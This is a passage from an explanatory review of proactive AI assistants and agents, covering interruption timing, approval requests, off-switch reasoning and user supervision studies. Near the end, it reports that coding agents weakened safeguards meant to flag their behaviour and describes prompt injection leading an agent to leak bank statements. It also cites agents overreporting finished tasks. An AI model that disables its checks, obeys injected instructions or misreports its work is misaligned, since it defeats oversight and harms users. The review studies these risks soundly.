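| Claude Opus 5.5 | 31.8% | 6.8% | 10.9% | 8.4% | 69.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 3.6% | 0.9% | 21.4% | 14.6% | 65.3% |
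| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.6% | 0.1% | 24.3% | 16.1% | 56.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.5% | 0.1% | 26.3% | 14.8% | 51.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0% | 1.5% | 27.8% | 17.3% | 30.4% |

Helping too early or too much was the most common problem, accounting for 61.2% of the responses that annotators rejected across all ten models. Most models rarely missed needed help by doing nothing, but only because they rarely did nothing. The two best models held back far more often and were usually right to. But when they did nothing, annotators thought they should have helped in 24% of cases for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 21% for Claude Opus 5.5. Making a model hold back more often will therefore replace some false alarms with missed help unless its judgement also improves.

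Looking things up may improve that judgement. The five proprietary models searched the simulated files and apps about twice as often as the five open-weight models, and their responses were acceptable 63.1% of the time on average, compared with 47.6% for the open-weight models. The proprietary models may have been more capable in other ways, so the extra searching may explain only part of the gap.

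The real rate of false alarms could be higher than in the table, because every story contained something the person needed or could benefit from, whereas during most of an ordinary day there is nothing for an assistant to do. A single annotator also judged each response on behalf of an invented person, and people might be more or less tolerant of an assistant in their own inbox. The strongest models available in late 2026 may do better, but they weren't among the ten tested.

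### Assistants that start contact

Some consumer products let the user decide in advance what will make the software start contact, so the software doesn't have to judge the right moment. Luo and colleagues give the example of Tasks in ChatGPT, which can send a reminder at a set time or perform a recurring action, such as summarizing the news at seven every morning. They also cite Apple's Check In, a safety feature that raises an alert if the user doesn't respond.

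A scheduled briefing is unlikely to interrupt people in the middle of a calculation if they have chosen a sensible time. But the assistant still has to decide what to include, and a briefing is due even on a day when nothing has happened. Yang's limit on how long an assistant may stay silent had the same weakness. Letting the assistant skip a day would be a simple remedy. An assistant that runs all the time and chooses when to speak can stay quiet when it has nothing useful to offer, but it needs judgement that the models in Pei and colleagues' test often lacked.

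The company that provides the assistant has its own reasons for having it contact people first. A daily message brings people back to an app whether or not it helps them, and the company can count how many people open the message much more easily than it can find out what they gained from it. Tang and colleagues' warning against maximising engagement or acceptance applies directly to such messages.

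Researchers often measure acceptance too. *Pro²Assist* (2026), for example, describes smart glasses that guide people through long practical tasks step by step. In its user survey, 75% of participants said the help closely matched what they were doing, and 95% rated its timing as excellent or acceptable. A fifth found the help somewhat lengthy or excessive. The ratings are good for a device that offers unprompted advice, but they don't show whether people did the tasks better than they would have with printed instructions.

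People's ratings of a feature can differ from its effect on their work. A company that kept only the features people liked might drop Chen and colleagues' frequent suggestions, which improved students' code, and keep Luo and colleagues' timer, which didn't help anyone get further with the puzzles. To find out whether a morning briefing is useful, a company could give it to some people automatically and to others only when they ask, then compare how many appointments or deadlines each group missed.

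### Skill and dependence

None of these studies can show whether unprompted help reduces people's skills or makes them more dependent on it. Kuo and colleagues' study lasted five working days, and they acknowledge that longer research is needed. Chen and colleagues' students spent 40 minutes coding. Neither study tested people again after taking the assistant away.

One student in Chen and colleagues' study didn't want constant suggestions, because relying on them could leave programmers without an understanding of their own code. Students in Pu and colleagues' study had a similar concern. Unprompted help could plausibly be worse for skill than help on request, because people who have to ask get practice in noticing problems, and an assistant that always points them out first removes that practice.

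Unprompted help could also make people less dependent on it. A student who gets enough reminders to write tests may start writing them unprompted. Luo and colleagues found that players who used more help also rated it more highly, and suggested that early success may have led to trust and then to further use. But people who liked the help from the start would also have used it more, so this correlation is poor evidence of growing dependence.

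A study that could settle the question would need to last for months. Researchers would randomly assign people either an assistant that offers help unprompted or one that waits for requests, with the same model and the same access to their work. They would measure the quality of people's work with the assistant, then take it away and see how well they managed alone, including whether they still noticed the kinds of problems it used to point out.

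## When should an AI agent stop and ask during a long task?

An AI agent should stop and ask when the answer could change what it does next and a mistake would do more harm than the interruption. Horvitz's thresholds apply the same idea to a single action, but it is harder to apply to a long task. The agent may take hundreds of steps with software tools to produce the result the user requested, and these can involve many choices the user couldn't foresee.

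Suppose the owner of the plumber's invoice asks an agent to gather last year's house bills for the tax return. The agent searches the inbox, downloads invoices, logs in to suppliers' websites and fills in a spreadsheet. It might have to stop for three different reasons:

- *A missing preference.* Some bills are for a flat that the owner rents out, and the request didn't mention whether to put them in the same spreadsheet. The agent should show the options and ask which one the owner wants.
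- *A risky action.* The agent has found 400 messages that look like duplicates and could delete them. It should show what it would delete, explain whether the owner could get the messages back, and ask for permission.
- *A failure.* The electricity company's website wants a code from the owner's phone. The agent should explain what it needs and what it will do once it has the code.

An "Approve" button suits only the deletion. The user can't use it to specify how many spreadsheets the agent should make or to log in to the electricity company's website.

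### Choices that belong to the user

An agent can spoil more tasks by making choices for the user without asking than by making plain mistakes. In a study reported in *Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025), four blind or low-vision people used a browser agent for everyday web tasks for a week. The agent reported finishing 484 tasks but completed only 189 correctly. It made a plain mistake in 113. In the other 182, the request left a choice open and the agent made it without asking.

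In 107 of those 182 cases, the user had left out something the task needed, such as a travel date. In the other 75, several options fitted the request equally well. One participant asked for the cheapest sparkling water, and the agent picked one of several at the same price without mentioning that the others had different flavours or better ratings.

Interviews showed that, in 95% of such cases, participants hadn't realised there was more than one option. People can't correct a choice they don't know about, so the agent has to tell them about it. Sighted people may have the same problem if they do something else while the agent works, though the study didn't test this.

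Peng and colleagues then built Morae, an agent that checks for open choices at every step. It first carries out any actions that would reveal the options, such as sorting products by price. It then generates questions about the task, such as whether several items match the request, and tries to answer them from the user's words, the screen and its previous actions. If a choice is still open, it gathers any details it still needs to describe the options, then pauses and shows them as buttons or text fields, along with any default values.

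They tested Morae on 256 tasks, half of which needed a pause, against simpler versions of the same agent and OpenAI's Operator, a commercial agent that controls a web browser:

| Method | Needed pauses that it made | Share of its pauses that were right | Success when a pause was needed | Success when no pause was needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told to pause if preferences are unclear | 18.6% | 60.0% | 18.0% | 33.1% |
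| Questions generated once, at the start | 40.8% | 30.2% | 32.3% | 25.0% |
| New questions at every step | 57.9% | 32.6% | 41.1% | 27.9% |
| Operator | 59.1% | 58.7% | 50.8% | 55.5% |
| Morae | 69.8% | 59.7% | 65.6% | 44.8% |

Telling the agent to pause when it was unsure hardly worked. It found many more of the open choices when it generated new questions at every step than when it generated them once, probably because some choices appear only after the agent opens a menu or a list. But most of the resulting pauses were wrong until Morae also finished the actions that reveal choices before pausing.

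Morae still paused wrongly two times in five, and Operator did better on tasks that needed no pause. The scoring was strict, since a pause one step early counted as wrong. But these tasks took only about five steps. Over hundreds of steps, even a small chance of a needless pause at each step would cause many interruptions.

In a second study, ten blind or low-vision people tried nine tasks with each of three agents. They completed an average of 5.5 with Morae, 3.9 with Operator and 2.6 with the agent on which Peng and colleagues had based Morae. They also made more choices that matched their preferences when using Morae. Tasks took longer with Morae, at 129 seconds compared with 87 for Operator. Some of the benefit may have come from Morae's sounds and spoken feedback. Operator showed its work as a video of a remote browser, which is little use to people who can't see it. One participant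 was happy with fewer pauses, but thought other blind users might want more.

### When the agent gets stuck

An agent that fails silently leaves the user with nothing to respond to. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 people use Operator and Manus, another commercial agent. Each person tried two of three tasks, which were planning a holiday, making slides and deciding how to spend $2,000 on their own development. All the participants were new to agents, though most of them used chatbots often.

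Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a suspected bot. Operator usually froze without an error message. Some blamed their own computer's security settings, and others didn't notice that anything had gone wrong.

Even when Operator asked for help, people could misunderstand the request. Operator needed them to take over the browser, log in to Google Slides and hand back control, but some thought it was telling them to make the slides. One complained, "I'm giving you a job, and you're throwing the job back at me."

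Shome and colleagues grouped the difficulties into five barriers:

- People didn't know what the agents could do or how much detail to give them, so the first request felt like a gamble.
- The agents expected trust too early, for instance by asking for passwords or choosing a hotel room without asking whether the person wanted one bed or two.
- They didn't adapt to how people liked to work. Some people wanted to help design every slide, and others wanted only the finished deck.
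- They produced too much text. Even people who wanted progress updates struggled to find the important ones.
- They judged their own progress badly and sometimes repeated steps that weren't working.

The participants still liked the agents. Average scores on a standard usability questionnaire ranged from 70 to 91 out of 100, depending on the agent and the task. Novelty may have raised the scores, and the researchers had chosen tasks they knew the agents could do. They also didn't compare the agents with a chatbot or with doing the work by hand. The study is therefore better evidence about what confuses beginners than about whether agents are worth using. Newer agents may also freeze less often.

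Asking for help at the right time can let an agent complete some tasks it would otherwise fail. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that asks the user for help only after its own attempts have failed. Working alone, the prototype completed 30.3% of 162 difficult research tasks. With a language model playing a well-informed user, it completed 51.9%, although it asked for help in only 10% of the tasks.

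The requests for help can't account for all of that improvement. The simulated user also commented on the agent's plans, and it supplied the final answer in the 18% of tasks where the agent had none. It also had access to a human-written solution, so a real user who knew less would probably help less.

### What is an approval worth?

Asking permission is useful only if the person can tell good actions from bad ones. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, showed why with a model of a robot that a person may want to switch off. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the person, but it is unsure what that is. It is considering an action that could help or harm the person. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

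If the person always allows helpful actions and stops harmful ones, waiting is never worse on average than the other two options. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either way. The benefit of waiting is:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max{E[U], 0}

U is the value of the action to the person, and π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action of that value. E is the average over everything the robot considers possible. The last term is the value of the robot's better alternative, either acting at once or doing nothing.

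The same reasoning applies to an approval request. To use invented numbers, suppose the agent sorting the house bills is 80% sure that the 400 messages are duplicates. Deleting them is worth +10 if they are duplicates and −30 if they are not, and leaving them alone is worth 0.

- If the agent deletes them without asking, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2.
- If it asks an owner who never makes a mistake, the good deletion goes ahead and the bad one doesn't. The expected value is 0.8 × 10 = 8.
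- If the owner gives the wrong answer at a rate *e*, whether the deletion is good or bad, the expected value is 0.8 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.2 × *e* × 30 = 8 − 14*e*.

The penalty for interrupting the owner, *c*, is subtracted from the last two values. Asking is therefore better than acting if 8 − 14*e* − *c* is more than 2. With no penalty, asking is better as long as the owner is wrong less than about 43% of the time. With a penalty of 3, that limit falls to about 21%.

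If the owner approves every request, asking doesn't prevent any bad deletions, so the expected value is 2 again, minus the value lost to the interruption. Asking would do more harm if the agent were only 70% sure. Deleting would then be worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2, so an agent on its own should leave the messages alone, which is worth 0. If it asked this owner, the deletion would go ahead, and the expected value would be −2, minus the value lost to the interruption.

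Asking can also do harm when the agent is nearly certain. At 99% certainty, deleting without asking is worth 9.6, and asking a perfect owner first is worth 9.9. An owner who is wrong more than about 3% of the time would make asking worse than not asking, mostly by refusing good deletions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the result as a fine balance between the robot's uncertainty and the person's irrationality.

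When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allow for human error, they assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. This is reasonable if people consider each decision afresh, but less so if they have just clicked "Approve" on fifty harmless requests. If needless requests make people careless, they also make the important requests less useful.

### How do people supervise agents in practice?

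As people gain experience with an agent, they approve fewer actions one by one but interrupt more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes many sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from late 2025 and early 2026. By default, Claude Code asked for approval of each action, but users could turn on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions.

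Anthropic also counted how often people interrupted a turn, which lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. People with about 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%. Anthropic interprets this to mean that beginners check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

That is plausible, but the figures don't show whether the interruptions came in time or caught the important mistakes. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks. People who disliked the tool probably stopped using it long before session 750, which would make the remaining users look more trusting.

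Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites a 93% approval rate for permission requests. A careful person would approve 93% of requests if that share were for sensible actions, so the rate alone doesn't prove that people click without reading. In the deletion example, the careful owner approves 80%. To find out whether approvals work, a company would need to measure how many harmful requests people approve. It could do this by occasionally including a request for a simulated action that a careful person would refuse.

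Claude Code's own stops were mostly about something other than permission. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons in a sample of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions. These were the most common:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
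| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Almost half of Claude's stops were to offer a choice or clarify the request, so it would still ask most of its questions even with better rules about risky actions. People most often interrupted Claude to give it information it lacked, which also suggests that it sometimes should have asked and didn't.

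Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This is what a well-designed agent should do, but Anthropic warns that Claude may still stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

The median length of these turns was about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand ran for more than about 45 minutes. People may supervise an agent differently when they leave it running all afternoon than when they give it a short coding job, especially in fields where checking the result is harder than running a test.

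### Which actions need permission?

The simplest rule is to ask before every action that changes something. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that the default settings require approval for every file the agent writes and every command it runs. This is cautious, but the user can't start a large task and walk away. Some developers turn off all the checks, which Anthropic warns can have destructive results.

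Auto mode is a compromise in which a separate classifier checks each action beforehand for signs of danger, such as deleting many files at once. The user sees far fewer requests but depends on the classifier to spot harmful actions. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, agreed in August 2026 that this was better than constant requests, because people get tired of clicking "OK". He also pointed out that auto mode would not have prevented the action in 11% of the cases under discussion.

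Magentic-UI sorts actions by whether the user could reverse them. Its developers labelled each type of action in advance:

- Some are never irreversible, such as scrolling a page, and go ahead without a request.
- Some are always irreversible, such as uploading a file, and need the user's approval.
- Others might be irreversible, such as clicking a button. A language model looks at the particular click and decides whether to ask.

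This is more flexible than the higher thresholds Maes recommended for actions that are hard to reverse, because the same click can open a menu on one page and place an order on another. But the language model can misjudge the page.

In one study, 12 people used Magentic-UI to order a pizza, collect recipes and compare ticket prices at the same time. Six thought it shouldn't have asked before adding an item to a shopping cart, which is easy to undo. Those who discussed payments wanted to be asked before any money left their account. Two would rather have had too many requests than miss an important one. Four wanted to be able to change an action as well as approve or refuse it.

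Asking only before irreversible actions, rather than before every action, could remove nearly all requests. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions its models took through its public programming interface were irreversible. In a task of 200 steps with the same mix, the agent would ask once or twice. The estimate relies on Claude's judgement of individual actions. About half of these were in software engineering, so an agent that handles email or money would probably have to ask more often. A reversible action can also be part of a harmful series. For example, opening a private file may be safe by itself, but not if the agent then pastes the contents somewhere public.

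Approval requests also compete with other safeguards. The deletion example can be used to compare them, again with invented numbers:

| Safeguard | Assumptions | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent deletes the messages | 2 |
| Approval request | The owner is wrong 10% of the time, and the interruption costs 1 | 5.6 |
| Approval request | The owner approves everything, and the interruption costs 1 | 1 |
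| Limit set in advance | It blocks every bad deletion and a tenth of the good ones | 7.2 |
| Undo after a review | The owner catches 80% of bad deletions, each of which still costs 5 to repair, and the review costs 0.5 | 5.5 |

Limits set in advance work well here because they don't depend on the owner paying attention at the moment of deletion. Kasbah's lowest price protected sellers in the same way. OpenAI describes a stricter limit in a safety document for its GPT-5.2-Codex model. When its coding agent works in the cloud, it runs in an isolated container with no network access by default. Magentic-UI lets users list the websites its browser may visit, and it must ask before visiting any others.

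The figure of 7.2 is correct only if a simple rule can separate good deletions from bad ones. A rule such as "only delete messages with identical text and attachments" might come close. A ban on all deletion would be worth 0, because it would also block the good ones.

Limits also work only if the agent can't remove them. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The limits therefore need to be kept where the agent has no permission to edit them.

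Undo makes a serious mistake less serious if someone notices it in time. If the owner in the example caught only 20% of the bad deletions instead of 80%, the value of reviewing afterwards would fall from 5.5 to 2.5. Magentic-UI's users varied greatly in how carefully they checked its work. One reviewed the code and every screenshot, while others looked closely only if the answer seemed odd. Another said "I'm just gonna trust it" after noticing that the agent had taken aquarium prices from an unofficial website.

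A designer can often add a way to undo an action that lacks one. The agent can move messages to a recoverable folder instead of deleting them, or write an email and leave it as a draft. The user can then review dozens of actions at once instead of being interrupted to approve each one.

Undoing an action doesn't help once private information has left the computer. Willison worries most about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the agent in a web page or document that it reads. The agent might then try to send the owner's bank statements to a stranger. Blocking network access would prevent this. An approval request would prevent it only if it showed the owner what the agent was sending and to whom.

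Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company has a commercial interest in fewer requests, but the off-switch calculation supports the company on this point. The calculation doesn't support removing requests for the few actions that are uncertain, harmful if wrong and impossible to undo, where a careful person's veto is most valuable.

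### Plans that people can see and change

A visible plan lets the user settle some choices before the agent starts, when they are easy to change. Magentic-UI first asks about anything it finds unclear in the request, then shows its plan as a list of steps. The user can rewrite, add or remove steps, or describe a change in words, and the agent begins only when the user accepts the plan. While the agent works, the user can watch its browser, pause the agent, take over the mouse and hand control back.

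This restores much of what Shneiderman valued in direct manipulation. The task becomes an object on the screen that the user can inspect and alter, while the agent still does the tedious part. It also narrows the gulf of evaluation, which delegation tends to widen, because the user can compare the agent's actions with its stated plan.

Seven of the 12 people in the study edited plans, usually to add their own preferences. People also paused the agent or took over when they saw it searching for hotels in a blog post, or when they wanted to make a decision themselves.

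Editing a plan is direct manipulation only if the edit changes what the agent does. Three people were disappointed that the agent didn't incorporate their changes to the plan, and one said it "had a set idea of what it wanted to do". This is worse than having no editor, because the screen shows one plan while the agent follows another. A user's request for a change is also permission to make it, and three people found it excessive to have to approve the new version of the plan after requesting the change.

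A plan can't settle everything in advance. In three of the four sets of test tasks, Magentic-UI's median plan had two steps, such as finding a list of papers and putting it in a spreadsheet. A plan that short won't include the choice between two equally cheap drinks. A much longer plan would list more of the choices, but people already found the plans wordy, and the agent can't list options on a page it hasn't opened. It makes sense to agree on the main steps first and pause for the choices that turn up later, as Morae does.

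Two people wanted the agent to group its questions. For the house bills, it could finish every invoice that raises no questions, then list the doubtful ones with its best guess beside each. This would disrupt the user less than twenty separate interruptions. A question can wait only if its answer doesn't affect the work done in the meantime, so the agent should ask about the spreadsheet's layout first.

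People also need to be able to edit the finished work directly. In Shome and colleagues' study, one person asked Manus to remove a block of text from a slide and felt this took longer than making the other seven slides. Others wanted better pictures or less text but found it hard to explain exactly what they meant. Shome and colleagues recommend comments attached to the work, a version history and a way to undo only some of the changes. Four of Magentic-UI's users similarly wanted to return to an earlier step, correct it and rerun the task from there.

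It is harder to decide how much of the agent's activity to display. Some of Shome and colleagues' participants wanted to see only the final result, and others wanted regular updates. A short list of milestones that expands to show details would suit both groups. It would also help people return to a task after doing something else, which some of Magentic-UI's users found difficult.

### Why one level of autonomy doesn't suit every task

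The same agents can be reliable at one job and unreliable at another. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, measures this among the company's own researchers. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI estimated that between August and mid-October its agents succeeded without human help in 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but in 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

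Agents were also less likely to complete longer tasks without help. In October, they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight.

Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, treats the 25% as a 75% failure rate, but some of the tasks counted as failures may have succeeded after a person stepped in. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that, over six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. An agent that can't finish alone may still be worth using if it asks for help at the right time.

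How much freedom an agent gets should depend on how much harm its failures do, as well as how often it succeeds. Suppose success is worth 10 in both jobs. If an agent misses a problem in a training run, the company may waste days of expensive computing, so call that −40. If it writes bad code, tests catch it before release and the only loss is some time, so call that −2. Working alone, the agent would then be worth 0.79 × 10 − 0.21 × 40 = −0.5 for monitoring and 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 2 = 1 for coding. With these invented values, coding is the safer job to delegate, even though the agent succeeds at it less often.

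The two jobs also need different safeguards. The coding agent can try anything in a sandbox, as long as it needs approval to release anything. Approval requests would do little for the monitoring agent, because it can't ask about a problem it hasn't noticed. It needs an independent check, such as an automatic alarm or a person who reviews a sample of runs.

These settings will also need regular changes. The share of two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed alone doubled between March, when it was 23%, and October. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they handed over, so the agents may not have improved by that much. Even so, a rule requiring approval at every stage that made sense in the spring could, by autumn, lead people to click "Approve" without reading.
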